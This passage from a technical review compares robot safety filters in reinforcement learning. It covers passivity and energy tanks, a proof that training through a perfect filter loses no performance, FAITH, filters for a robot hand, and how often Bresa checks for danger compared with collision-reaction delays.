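The maze arm has to touch the walls, so its shield would have to limit force instead of distance. Force depends on the surface as well as on the arm. If a wall pushes back with 100,000 newtons for each metre the peg presses into it, the force reaches 30 newtons after 0.3 mm. At 10 cm per second, the peg covers that distance in about 3 milliseconds, or three cycles of a typical control loop. Against foam with a hundredth of the stiffness, the peg would have to press in 3 cm to reach the same force.

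A shield without the wall's position and stiffness must assume the worst case, so the arm could barely move. If the designer assumes a softer wall than the real one, the proof fails on contact. The humanoid's speed violations may be a mild example of this problem, even though its designers had a model of the whole robot and it was walking on a floor.

In his thesis, Zhang therefore limits the arm's energy. A system is *passive* if it cannot release more energy than it has stored or received. Two passive systems in contact cannot create energy, so they cannot vibrate ever more strongly against each other. A wall or a loose bolt is passive whatever its stiffness, so the designer only has to make the arm passive and does not need a model of the wall.

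An arm with a fixed stiffness and damping is passive, but changing the stiffness can add energy. The energy in a spring is

½ × stiffness × (position error)²

With a position error of 3 cm, a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre corresponds to 0.135 joules of stored energy. If the task policy raises the stiffness to 1,000 newtons per metre without moving the arm, the stored energy rises to 0.45 joules, and the motors supply the difference. A policy that repeatedly stiffens the arm when the error is large and softens it when the error is small can add energy to a vibration.

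Zhang limits this with an *energy tank*, a software record of how much energy the spring may still deliver. When the tank is nearly empty, the controller keeps the stiffness at its previous value. A separate power limit scales down the spring and damping forces, because even a small amount of energy can cause a hard blow if the arm releases it at once. In the simulated deployment tests, the tank started with 6 joules and the power limit was 0.5 watts.

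These limits change what the policy's actions do, so Zhang also trained some policies with energy limits. Tighter limits made learning harder. The success rate in simulated tests was 100% without energy limits, 99.3% with a budget of 8 joules, and 91.3% with 4 joules. Adding a power limit to the 8-joule budget reduced average success to 62%, with large differences between training runs.

Zhang tested four policies on a real arm, three times each, with the passivity controls active. The three that had trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine trials. The fourth, trained without them, failed once when it pressed too hard at a turn, even though the controls kept the arm passive. Passivity prevents contact from becoming unstable, but it does not cap the contact force. Zhang's system still relies on a learned safety critic and recovery policy to limit that force.

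## What separating safety from the task costs in performance

A safety filter can override the actions a robot's task policy chooses, so it can also stop the robot from doing its job. Critics of separation say that overrides make a robot timid, jerky or stuck. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) attributes unwanted behaviour that often lowers performance to the separation between controller and filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) warns that a policy with no knowledge of its filter can behave too conservatively. However, Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that a robot can learn safety and the task separately and still end up with the best safe policy.

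Much of the dispute depends on whether the task policy trains with the filter in place. The proof covers only policies trained this way, so it does not apply to the critics' worst cases, which come from policies trained without the filter.

### Policies that fight their filters

Suppose a robot has to touch a target behind an obstacle. The task policy moves the hand forward and the safety filter moves it back. The hand is still short of the target, so the policy moves it forward again. Engineers call this oscillation *chattering*.

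Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, trace chattering to filters that minimize only the change to the next action, even if they have to make larger changes later. Their filter, which also accounts for its later corrections, reduced chattering on a real Crazyflie drone by a factor of more than four.

The problem can make a larger robot move violently. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 humanoid copy a reaching motion that led its hand into a forbidden zone around a basketball. A barrier filter was active in every trial. With a policy trained without the filter, the robot thrashed so hard that operators stopped 5 of the 10 trials, and it spent 47% of the recorded time in violation. After further training with the filter on, the robot completed all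 10 trials and spent 8% of the time in violation.

Mohnot and colleagues identify several causes. The filter changes how the body responds to commands, so a policy that learned to balance without it can lose its coordination. In one simulation, correcting the torso made the robot bend sharply forward and raise a knee. The policy also still scores better by reaching into the forbidden zone. Finally, it gets no information about the obstacle, so it has no basis for choosing which side to pass on until the filter has intervened.

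A policy can avoid chattering without joint training. Mohnot and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second policy, which was based on a different motion-copying system and had not trained with the filter. It completed all 10 trials and spent 7.6% of the time in violation.

### A proof that nothing need be lost

Oh and colleagues look for the policy that earns the most reward among those that never cause a violation. Their proof relies on a *perfect filter*, which has two properties:

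- Whatever the task policy proposes, the filter outputs an action that is certain to keep the robot in the feasible set.
- If the proposed action already meets that condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

They then treat the filter as part of the robot's environment. In this *filtered environment*, the policy proposes an action a in state s, the filter turns it into φ(s, a), and the policy receives the reward and next state that φ(s, a) produces.

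An invented example shows why this matters. A robot at a corner has three options, and its filter replaces any unsafe choice with a stop:

| Proposed action | Safe? | Value without the filter | Action with the filter | Value with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the corner | No | 10 | Stop | 4 |
| Go round | Yes | 6 | Go round | 6 |
| Stop | Yes | 4 | Stop | 4 |

A policy trained without the filter tries to cut the corner, so once engineers add the filter, the robot stops and earns 4. A policy trained with the filter has learned that cutting the corner earns only 4, so it goes around and earns 6, the most any safe policy can earn.

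The proof generalises this example. By the first property, every proposal ends in a safe action. By the second, every safe action remains available, because the policy only has to propose it. In any state, and for any estimate V of future reward, the best choice is therefore worth the same in both problems:

max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ] = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

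The left side defines the best achievable value in the filtered environment, and the right side defines the best value for a safe policy. The two sides are always equal, and each definition has exactly one solution because γ is below 1, so the two best values are the same. If training gets within a small distance of the best value in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are equally close to the value of the best safe policy. The reward needs no safety term, and the policy needs no information about the filter.

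Apart from technical conditions, the theorem assumes that:

- every training episode starts in the feasible set;
- the environment and the reward do not change over time, and rewards are bounded;
- a perfect filter exists and stays the same;
- the learning algorithm would converge in an ordinary environment of this kind.

The theorem says where training ends up, but not how long it takes. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

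They tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safety tasks. In one task the car drove to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it followed a circle as fast as possible without crossing the surrounding walls. Both filters used a fallback policy that had learned to avoid violations. The first relied on a neural network's estimate of safety. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could come to a stop.

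The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The network allowed some, but fewer than either Constrained Policy Optimization or an ordinary policy whose episodes ended at the first violation. The filtered policies' final scores matched or beat those of both comparison methods. On the circle, the policy with the simulating filter learned fastest and scored highest, probably because the filter kept it from wasting time on attempts that would have hit the wall.

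These results support the theorem under favourable conditions. The filter with no violations could use the simulator to predict the car's motion, and a physical robot has no model of itself that accurate. The fallback policy had also trained for 2 million steps beforehand, which the violation counts leave out. Oh and colleagues compared the methods after 100,000 or 150,000 steps of task training.

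### Where learned filters depart from the proof

When a learned critic overestimates danger, the filter blocks actions that the best safe policy needs, and further task training can't recover them. In the corner example, a filter that wrongly rejected going round would leave the robot with 4. When the critic underestimates danger, the robot can leave the feasible set, and the theorem doesn't apply outside that set. A hard external push can also move the robot out of the set.

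The theorem also requires a fixed filter. *Bresa*'s critic keeps learning alongside the task policy, and its estimates depend on that policy, so a proposal that the filter accepts early in training may trigger an override later.

The proof also assumes that the policy chooses its action from the full state, including everything that affects the filter. The humanoid policies in Mohnot and colleagues' study did not meet this assumption because they could not observe the obstacles. In simulated household scenes, the policy that later thrashed on the real robot spent 23.8% of the time in violation after training without the filter and 19.3% after training with it. Training with the filter reduced violation time to 5.0% when Mohnot and colleagues also gave the policy information the filter had already calculated, such as the distance to the nearest constraint, the speed of approach and which changes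 of action would help.

Even a perfect filter can make learning harder. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes *action aliasing*, in which a filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action. For example, if a vehicle can safely steer by up to 10 degrees, the filter changes proposals of 11 and 60 degrees to 10. Both earn the same reward, so the policy gets no sign that 11 was closer to the safe range. The best policy is unchanged, but the learner has less information for finding it.

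A common remedy is to penalise the policy for needing corrections. In the household scenes, adding these penalties reduced the same policy's violation time from 5.0% to 1.7%, but increased its average position error from 3.5 to 4.3 cm. The penalties also return to the task policy's objective a safety term that, by the theorem, is unnecessary with a perfect filter.

### *FAITH*: training through a learned filter

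*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied the theorem's recipe with a filter that learns without a model of the robot. A critic judges actions, a network corrects them, and the task policy trains through the corrections. (Lead author Songyuan Zhang is not the Zhang who developed *Bresa*.)

The designer first defines a harm score, h, which is negative when the robot is safe and grows with the severity of a violation. The critic estimates the lowest peak harm the robot can still achieve after taking an action:

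Q(s, a) = max( h(s), lowest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′ )

Suppose h measures how many cm the robot reaches into a protected area, so h is −50 when the robot is 50 cm outside. If the proposed action would lead the robot 10 cm inside even with the best possible actions afterward, Q is 10 and the action is unacceptable. If Q is zero or less, the robot can still avoid a violation, so the critic's estimates of Q approximate the feasible set. Checking every possible next action is infeasible, so a backup policy learns to pick the least harmful one.

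The correction network is a *residual filter*: it adds a correction to the task policy's action instead of replacing the action. Training minimises

(size of correction)² + λ × max(0, Q + safety margin)

where Q is the critic's value for the corrected action. If the proposal is safe, the ideal correction is zero. Otherwise the result depends on λ. Take an action that is a single number, where the policy proposes 1, Q = a − 0.2 and the margin is zero, so anything up to 0.2 is safe. With λ = 1 the formula is lowest at 0.5, which is still unsafe. From λ = 1.6 upwards it is lowest at 0.2, the nearest safe action. *FAITH* therefore raises λ to a high value during training. When its developers cut the maximum to a quarter in a simple simulated system, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to almost zero.

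The same formula works when no safe action exists. Suppose the action can range from −1 to 1 and Q = a + 1.5, so every action causes some harm. With λ at 4 or more, the network changes a proposed action of 1 to −1, the least harmful action. A filter that looks for the nearest safe action would find none and would need a separate emergency rule.

The task policy trains on the task reward alone. It learns from the results of the corrected actions, as in Oh and colleagues' filtered environment. The critic, backup policy and correction network learn at the same time from stored experience. The backup policy sometimes controls the simulated robot, so that the critic also trains on the results of the backup policy's actions.

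Zhang, Singh and colleagues first compared *FAITH* with constrained training on a simulated object moving along a line, where the reward favored leaving the safe zone. *FAITH* kept the object safe whenever it started in the feasible set. *FAITH* scored −220.6, close to the optimal controller's −219.4. Results from a method with Lagrange multipliers varied widely between training runs. Another method, which alternated between raising reward and reducing violations, sometimes let the object leave the safe zone. In a simulated driving task, *FAITH* was the only method tested that had no violations.

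The larger test used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints. It had to keep its whole body out of protected areas that stood for people. In one task it followed walking commands, and in the other it also received a push at the start. Each result covers 4,096 episodes:

| | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Pushed: safe episodes | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
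| Barrier filter, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier filter, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| *FAITH* | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

While walking, *FAITH* kept 97% of the unfiltered return and had a violation in about 2 of the 4,096 episodes. This is much safer than the unfiltered policy but only slightly safer than the barrier filter with α = 1, which had about 12 unsafe episodes and almost the same return. The barrier filter used a very simple model of the robot and ran on a policy trained without it. The table leaves out constrained methods because they performed poorly on the humanoid.

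Safety reduced performance much more when the robot was pushed. *FAITH*'s return was 35% below that of the unfiltered policy, because the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. In the episodes where every method failed, the robot using *FAITH* went about 40% less far into the area than the unfiltered robot. In demonstrations with a physical G1 beside boxes that represented a person, the robot recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a stronger one. The demonstrations did not include counts of successes or violations.

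Removing parts of the system showed how much performance depends on training the policy through the filter. In the driving task, the full *FAITH* system scored 19.20. When the policy trained without experiencing the filter's corrections, the score fell to 8.96 and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%. A new policy trained through *FAITH*'s finished filter scored 18.46, with no violations. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the runs behind the 8.96 varied widely, but the pattern matches the corner example, with most of the loss coming from a policy that had not adapted to its filter.

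### A filter added to a finished robot hand

Retraining a task policy can take much longer than training a safety filter for it. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a robot hand with 16 joints to move an object to a requested position and orientation in the hand. Dropping the object counted as a safety violation. Each policy took 28 to 42 hours to train, and training a residual filter on top of the frozen policy took about four more hours.

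Their filter adapts *ResSafe*, a method that an overlapping team of researchers developed for humanoids earlier in 2026. The filter sees the task policy's proposed action and the state of the hand and object, but not the goal. For every step without a drop it earns

1 / (1 + w × average squared correction)

The reward for a step without correction is 1. If the filter shifts every joint command by half its maximum value, the reward is 0.89 with w = 0.5 and 0.67 with w = 2. A drop ends the episode, so the filter gets the most reward by keeping hold of the object with small corrections. The original *ResSafe* reward subtracted a penalty from 1, so large corrections could make it negative. Dropping the object early might then increase the filter's total reward, just as ramming a wall could in the maze.

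Chuang and colleagues trained the filter with many values of w and gave it the current value as an input. An operator can therefore make the finished filter more or less cautious without retraining it.

They tested the hand on a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass, at six wrist orientations. One version of the policy got the object's position from motion-capture cameras around the hand, and the other used a single camera on the wrist. Each column covers 1,200 goals on the real hand, with w = 0.5 when the filter was on:

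| | Motion capture, no filter | Motion capture, filter | Wrist camera, no filter | Wrist camera, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached | 95.2% | 91.5% | 71.8% | 66.7% |
| Goals reached within half the error | 75.6% | 67.2% | 38.3% | 31.8% |
| Drops | 16 | 4 | 88 | 46 |
| Average goals reached before the first drop, out of 50 | 31.8 | 42.9 | 17.8 | 26.0 |

With motion capture, the filtered hand reached 44 fewer goals and dropped objects 12 fewer times, or between three and four fewer goals for each drop avoided. The duck accounted for 29 of those 44 goals. The ratio was lower for the wineglass, with three fewer goals and two fewer drops. With the wrist camera, the hand reached only about one and a half fewer goals per drop avoided, but it still dropped the wineglass 40 times in 300 goals.

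Chuang and colleagues' tests are some of the best evidence on the cost of separation, because they cover more than 13 hours of operation on a physical robot. The cost is what one would expect from a filter that has no information about the goal, and it varies by task. When they had the robot hand spin a lightbulb with the palm up, the filter reduced the average from 1.24 turns per goal to 0.74. The hand dropped nothing with or without the filter, so in this test the filter only slowed it down.

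The filter also made the hand worse at three longer tasks, in which the hand was mounted on an arm:

| Task | Successes without the filter | Successes with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a wineglass and flip it over and back | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Screw in a lightbulb until it lights | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Pick up a duck and place it upright | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Only the duck result shows a sizeable difference, and Chuang and colleagues say the reasons are hard to determine. Picking things up and screwing in a bulb were far outside what the policy and the filter were trained on. The filter had also learned only to keep an object in the hand, which may interfere with a task that ends by letting go of it.

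### Replacing an action or correcting it

A filter can switch to a fallback action or make a smaller change to the proposed one. Under the theorem, any safe replacement leads to the same best policy in the end, but the choice matters when the filter is imperfect or the policy is still learning.

Chuang and colleagues compared both kinds of filter in simulation on the rubber duck, in 1,024 simulated hands with 50 goals each. The switching filter used the task policy's action until its critic predicted a drop, then used a fallback. The nearest-action filter searched for the smallest change that its critic rated safe enough:

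| Filter | Goals reached | Goals that ended in a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Small learned corrections | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Nearest action, three settings | 82.0–87.4% | 4.8–6.6% |
| Switching | 79.3% | 8.2% |

Switching reduced task performance the most and prevented few drops. Chuang and colleagues suggest that many drops are hard to predict, because an object in a seemingly firm grip can slip after a barely visible finger movement. A filter that adjusts every action slightly need not identify the dangerous moment in advance.

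The advantage of small corrections is less certain than the table suggests. Chuang and colleagues trained three such filters for each object and picked the one that reached the most goals. In another simulated test with the duck, three filters reached an average of only 80.4% of goals. The researchers also trained the competing filters with a different learning algorithm, so the style of intervention was not the only difference.

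*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested a correcting filter that assisted human drivers in motorsport. The filter intervened more smoothly than a switching filter and gave the drivers a greater sense of control.

Abrupt switching can also disrupt learning. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, mix the task policy's action with that of a safe controller:

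action = (1 − m) × task action + m × safe action

The share m rises from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the safety boundary. As m rises, mixing reduces the random variation the policy uses to explore, so the robot explores less as danger grows. At m = 0.8, that variation is a fifth of its normal size.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The safe controller pulled the cart to the centre, while the task was to hold it 10 or 20 cm away. With abrupt switching, overrides became less frequent at first, but the improvement stalled after about 20,000 steps and the critic's errors grew. With mixing, the policy relied less and less on the safe controller. On a simulated drone, mixing scored 741 with no violations, while switching scored 17.5 with an average of 50 violations. But switching scored slightly better in a simulated blood-sugar task. A physical cart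 also learned safely with mixing in three runs.

Mixing also has limits. The method needs a safe controller, which Cao and colleagues build from a model of the system. The average of two safe actions can also be unsafe. If one action steers the robot left around an obstacle and the other steers it right, their average will drive it straight into the obstacle. The method reduces this risk by giving the safe controller full control at the boundary.

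### Which part to train first

Oh and colleagues train the filter first and then train the task policy through it. This order fits the theorem best, because the filter doesn't change while the policy learns. One filter can serve many tasks as long as the robot and the definition of a violation stay the same. But the filter has to be accurate in states that no task policy has visited. If it blocks too much there, it will restrict every policy trained through it.

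*FAITH* trains the task policy and the safety filter together. This lets the critic learn from the states the task policy reaches, but the policy and the filter each have to adapt while the other changes. The critic also has to learn from experience of the backup policy. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues left out that experience, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 97.7% in the driving task and to 83.9% in the simpler task.

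Chuang and colleagues train the filter last, on a frozen policy, which is the quickest way to make an existing robot safer. But the policy never learns to avoid the filter's corrections, so they keep reducing the robot's performance. Engineers would also have to retrain the filter if the policy or the object changed.

Further training can recover some of the lost performance. Mohnot and colleagues take a finished policy and continue training it with an existing filter switched on. This stopped their first humanoid policy from thrashing and improved its accuracy. With the second policy, violation time on the real robot fell from 7.6% to 5.2%, but the average position error rose from 5.5 to 12.2 cm. They suspect that this policy drifted because it had no information about its position in the room.

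A policy trained through a filter should normally keep that filter, as with a shield that replaces actions. If stopping were the best safe action in the corner example, the policy could do equally well by proposing to cut the corner, because the filter would make the robot stop. Without the filter, the robot would then cut the corner. A different filter might replace the same proposal with a worse action. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy can learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

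Some researchers train humanoid robots with a safety filter and then remove it. *CBF-RL* filters actions only during simulated training, because a humanoid has limited computing power and noisy sensors, and reports that the policy stays safe without the filter afterwards. *HULK* (2026) takes the same approach and penalizes the policy during training for proposing unsafe actions and for the corrections they require. The penalties train the policy to propose safe actions itself, which the task reward alone may not do. But *HULK* acknowledges that its policy does not inherit the filter's theoretical guarantee, so the robot's safety depends on how well the policy has learned to act safely without the filter.

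## Does checking more often make the robot safer?

*Bresa* checks for danger before every small move within an action. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a baseline from their earlier work that checks each action only once, and *Bresa* did better in every comparison they report. However, the two systems also differ in other ways, and none of the published experiments varied the checking rate alone.

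### Navigation: many more successes, slightly fewer collisions

In the navigation task, a simulated point crosses an area of 100 by 80 units, where six rectangular obstacles leave several narrow gaps. Zhang and colleagues trained each system 12 times with different random seeds, for 120 episodes each time. An episode ended when the point reached the goal, hit an obstacle or used up its 500 steps. The averages per training run were:

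| | *Bresa* | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 61.75 | 12.50 |
| Hit an obstacle | 1.08 | 2.08 |
| Neither | 57.17 | 105.42 |

*Bresa* reached the goal five times as often as the baseline but had only one fewer collision per 120 episodes. Over all 12 runs, it had 13 collisions and the baseline had 25. If the two systems were equally dangerous and collisions were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The baseline also spent longer among the obstacles, because most of its episodes ran to the full 500 steps.

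The baseline's success rate may be low because it intervenes early. With its higher discount factor, an exact critic would trigger the recovery policy five steps before a certain collision instead of two, and each step can be 3 units long. In a narrow gap, the recovery policy would then be in control much of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the discount factors, using the same values for both systems and 24 training runs per setting. They report that the two systems had similar numbers of successes, but *Bresa* had significantly fewer violations. These tests are better evidence for the reflex than the main comparison because they remove one difference between the systems.

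### Noise and drift

To test whether checks during a movement help when the robot drifts off course, Zhang and colleagues changed the random disturbance added to each small move. They scored each system by its ratio of successes to violations, averaged over 20 training runs. The drift figures below are calculated for a full action of 15 small moves with independent disturbances:

| Disturbance per small move (units) | Typical drift over a 3-unit action (units) | *Bresa*'s ratio compared with the baseline's |
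|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 3.9 times as high |
| 0.04 | 0.15 | 8.5 times as high |
| 0.08 | 0.31 | 7.6 times as high |

*Bresa*'s advantage roughly doubled when the noise doubled, but it did not grow further at the highest noise level. This is the most direct evidence that checking during the movement helps.

But *Bresa* also had a large advantage at the lowest noise level, where a typical action drifts by less than 3% of its length, so drift can hardly explain it. A likelier reason is that *Bresa*'s critic has an easier task. It evaluates whether the next 0.2 units are safe, while the baseline's critic must accept or reject a movement of up to 3 units as a whole. If only the last third of an action is dangerous, *Bresa* can carry out the first two-thirds.

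The noise study plots in Zhang's thesis show ratios of no more than about 4, but *Bresa*'s ratio in the main experiment is 57 at the same default noise level. The two experiments must have used different settings or calculated the ratio differently.

Zhang and colleagues tried maximum action lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, which changed how often the task policy made decisions. A maximum of 3 worked best. The distance between safety checks is a separate setting, which they fixed at 0.2 units in the main experiments. They report no tests of other distances.

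### The maze: fewer violations, uneven learning

In the maze, each system trained 12 times for 500 episodes. Both used the same discount factors and the same threshold. Zhang and colleagues report averages for all 12 runs and for the best three, from which the averages for the other nine follow:

| | *Bresa*: successes | *Bresa*: violations | Baseline: successes | Baseline: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
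| All 12 runs | 81.6 | 165.6 | 10.5 | 271.1 |
| Best three | 236.3 | 148.0 | 30.7 | 260.7 |
| Other nine | 30.0 | 171.5 | 3.8 | 274.6 |

Violations fell by 39%, and the improvement was similar in the best runs and the rest. This is stronger evidence of a safety benefit than the navigation result, because it is based on thousands of violations instead of 38. Even so, the robot exceeded its force limit in a third of *Bresa*'s training episodes, which is too often for it to learn safely on fragile hardware.

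The gain in successes was much less even across runs. Three of the twelve runs produced most of the successes, and in the other nine the arm got through the maze in only about 6% of episodes. *Bresa*'s success-to-violation ratio was 0.49, roughly twelve times the baseline's 0.04, but most of that improvement came from the uneven gain in successes, which rose nearly eightfold while violations fell by a factor of only 1.6.

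The training counts also exclude the 6,034 violations from the random pushes before training, and the reflex prevented about 105 per training run. The pushes are harmless in simulation, but on a real arm it would take more than 50 training runs to prevent as many violations as they caused.

### The trained policy in simulation and on a real arm

Zhang and colleagues tested the policy from the best training run 200 times in the simulated maze. It succeeded 196 times and committed two violations, which is compatible with a true violation rate between about 0.1% and 3.6%, at 95% confidence. They do not report the same test for the baseline. In the earlier *SRL-VIC* experiments, a policy with no checks during its movements completed 100 simulated runs without a violation, although it had trained for three times as many episodes in a slightly different maze. So there is no evidence that *Bresa*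 is safer than its predecessor once both have finished training.

For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues extended the best run's training from 500 to 1,500 episodes and moved the policy to a seven-jointed Franka arm. The arm completed ten runs in a row with no violations, in conditions that included added obstacles and a person pushing it with a stick. They also published an uncut video of ten consecutive runs, filmed from two angles.

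Ten clean runs are a small sample. An arm with a 26% chance of a violation on each run would still complete ten runs without one about 5% of the time, so the test can only rule out rates above 26% at 95% confidence. The policy was also the best of 12, so the result is weak evidence of what a typical training run would produce.

The physical test also does not isolate the reflex's effect. The plotted path of the run with the stick includes a recovery action, so the reflex probably intervened at least once. But Zhang and colleagues do not say how often it intervened across the ten runs, and they did not repeat the runs with the reflex switched off. A well-trained task policy on a compliant arm might have done just as well alone.

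A bigger limitation is that the researchers compared *Bresa* only with their own earlier design, so the results don't show how it would fare against constrained reinforcement learning, a shield or a simple rule that stops the arm above a fixed force. Testing it against a force check run at the same rate would show how much it matters that the critic takes circumstances into account.

### How fast *Bresa* checks

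The paper describes the critic as running at "a higher frequency than the task solver" but gives no figure. The physical robot runs at 1,000 cycles a second, and the policy runs in a separate program that communicates with it. The paper doesn't specify whether the critic evaluates every cycle.

An appendix to Zhang's thesis lists 10 decisions a second for the task policy and 100 cycles a second for *Bresa*'s control loop. It also describes the system as moderately sensitive to control rates between 50 and 200 cycles a second, without giving results. The listed rates may belong to a different version of the system, because the appendix also gives a force limit of 20 newtons and a reflex threshold of 0.7, whereas the paper's values for the maze were 30 newtons and 0.45.

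The uncertainty matters because a critic that checks 1,000 times a second might detect a hard impact as it develops, while one that checks 100 times a second could miss it.

### What an extra check can save

A simple case shows how a check during a movement could limit force. Suppose the peg already rests against a wall, and the task policy chooses a full 3 cm move into it at the highest stiffness, 1,000 newtons per metre. As the controller moves its target into the wall, the force rises with the distance, and at 3 cm it reaches exactly the 30-newton limit. If the critic checks halfway and raises the alarm, the target stops at 1.5 cm and the force stays at about 15 newtons. More generally, the force can rise between checks by

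stiffness × distance the target advances between checks

| Evenly spaced checks per 3 cm move | Distance between checks | Rise at 1,000 N/m | Rise at 300 N/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 mm | 30 N | 9 N |
| 2 | 15 mm | 15 N | 4.5 N |
| 10 | 3 mm | 3 N | 0.9 N |
| 30 | 1 mm | 1 N | 0.3 N |

The first few checks bring most of the benefit. Going from one check to ten reduces the possible rise in force by 27 newtons, and going from ten to thirty reduces it by only another 2. Lowering the stiffness from 1,000 to 300 newtons per metre helps more than adding a second check. The reflex only stops the force from growing, so the peg keeps pressing on the wall until the recovery policy moves it away.

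This static estimate ignores the peg's momentum and the controller's damping. By this estimate, a straight push from rest reaches the limit but doesn't exceed it. A diagonal push into a corner could reach about 42 newtons, because the policy can move the target 3 cm in each direction. Many of the maze's violations probably came from a peg that was already moving when it hit something.

An impact leaves much less time. If a mass m moving at speed v hits a springy surface of stiffness k, and nothing else pushes on it, the force peaks at

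v × √(mk)

after a time of

(π/2) × √(m/k)

Suppose the moving arm behaves like a 2 kg mass, the wall's stiffness is 100,000 newtons per metre and the peg arrives at 10 cm per second. The force peaks at 45 newtons after about 7 milliseconds. If the robot checks every 10 milliseconds, the force may peak and fall between two checks. If it checked every millisecond, it would have several chances to detect the contact, but the motors would still need time to act.

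The speed v affects the size of the peak but not its timing. If the peg arrives at 5 cm per second, the force peaks at about 22 newtons, below the limit, however rarely the robot checks. Slowing down before hard contact is therefore more effective than reacting faster afterwards.

### What collision measurements show

Experiments with people and crash-test equipment confirm that the first moments of a hard impact are too short for a robot's controller to respond effectively. In *Collision Detection and Reaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2008) used a 14 kg robot arm with torque sensors in every joint and a 1-millisecond control cycle. They note that hard impacts between the arm and a head last only 4 to 10 milliseconds. The motors cannot reverse and remove the arm's energy in that time, so even instant detection would not reduce the measured risk of injury.

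For a softer collision, they built a spring-mounted sled that roughly imitates a human arm and hit it with the robot at 0.4 metres per second. They compared no reaction with four alternatives: stopping, retreating from the force, and two ways of going limp. The first force peak passed in under 25 milliseconds, and none of the reactions reduced it, but they did change what followed. When the robot stopped or retreated, it quickly lost contact with the sled, but the sled then swung back and hit it again. When the robot went limp in either way, the force faded to zero within 400 milliseconds.

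A human chest gives way more slowly, so a reaction has more time to help. At 0.7 metres per second, the system detected contact in about 14 milliseconds. Both of the tested reactions kept the force below about 75 newtons and brought it to zero within 100 milliseconds. Without a reaction, the force would have exceeded 150 newtons, a limit proposed in a safety standard at the time.

Vorndamme and colleagues divide a collision into two phases for this reason. In the first, the masses and materials of the robot and the person determine the force, and only a lighter robot, softer surfaces or a lower speed can reduce it. In the second, the contact changes slowly enough for control to help. They point out that most real injuries, and especially deaths, result from crushing in the second phase. A fast reflex can therefore prevent serious harm even though it can't reduce the force of the initial impact.

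The time between checks is only part of the delay. A sensor also has to register the contact, a filter has to separate the signal from noise, and the motors have to change the robot's motion. Haddadin and colleagues explain that stronger filtering reduces noise but delays detection. If the filter has a time constant of 10 milliseconds and the force suddenly jumps to twice the alarm threshold, the filtered signal takes about 7 milliseconds to reach the threshold, no matter how often the robot reads it.

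Delays vary widely between machines. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) tested a robot in which several linked arms move one platform, and *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) tested a wheeled robot that ran into a 13.6 kg dummy:

| Collision | Delay after contact | Contact over |
|---|---|---|
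| Robot arm and human chest, 0.7 m/s | About 14 ms until detection | Within 100 ms |
| Parallel robot | 15–18 ms until the reaction begins | Within 130 ms |
| Wheeled robot and dummy, 0.22 m/s | 105 ms until detection | Not given |

At its initial speed, the wheeled robot would travel about 2.3 cm before it detected the collision. Checking more often could reduce that distance only slightly.

Checking more often shortens only the wait for the next check, which averages half the interval between checks. If the rest of the robot's response takes 14 milliseconds, going from 10 to 100 checks a second reduces the average total delay from 64 to 19 milliseconds. Going from 100 to 1,000 reduces it only to 14.5 milliseconds.

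Acting at a lower force can also help. *Reacting to Contact* (2022) models what happens once the robot detects contact and accelerates away:

force = detection threshold − ½ × contact stiffness × acceleration × time²

If the threshold is 30 newtons, the stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre and the acceleration is 10 metres per second squared, contact ends after about 24 milliseconds. Lowering the threshold to 15 newtons shortens this to about 17 milliseconds and reduces the total push during the retreat (force multiplied by time) by almost two-thirds, but it also causes more false alarms.

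These limits apply to reactions after contact. *Bresa*'s critic could avoid the delay by predicting a violation, but only if its measurements contain early signs of one. Without a camera, the arm may not detect an unfamiliar obstacle until it hits it.

### Learning to act fast

In *Bresa*, the fast layer can only interrupt the task policy's action. *EvoControl* (Holt, Davchev and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a fast layer to choose the robot's movements. A slow policy decides what the robot should do next a few times a second, and a fast policy turns that decision into motor commands hundreds of times a second. The fast policy starts as a conventional controller, which training gradually replaces with a neural network.

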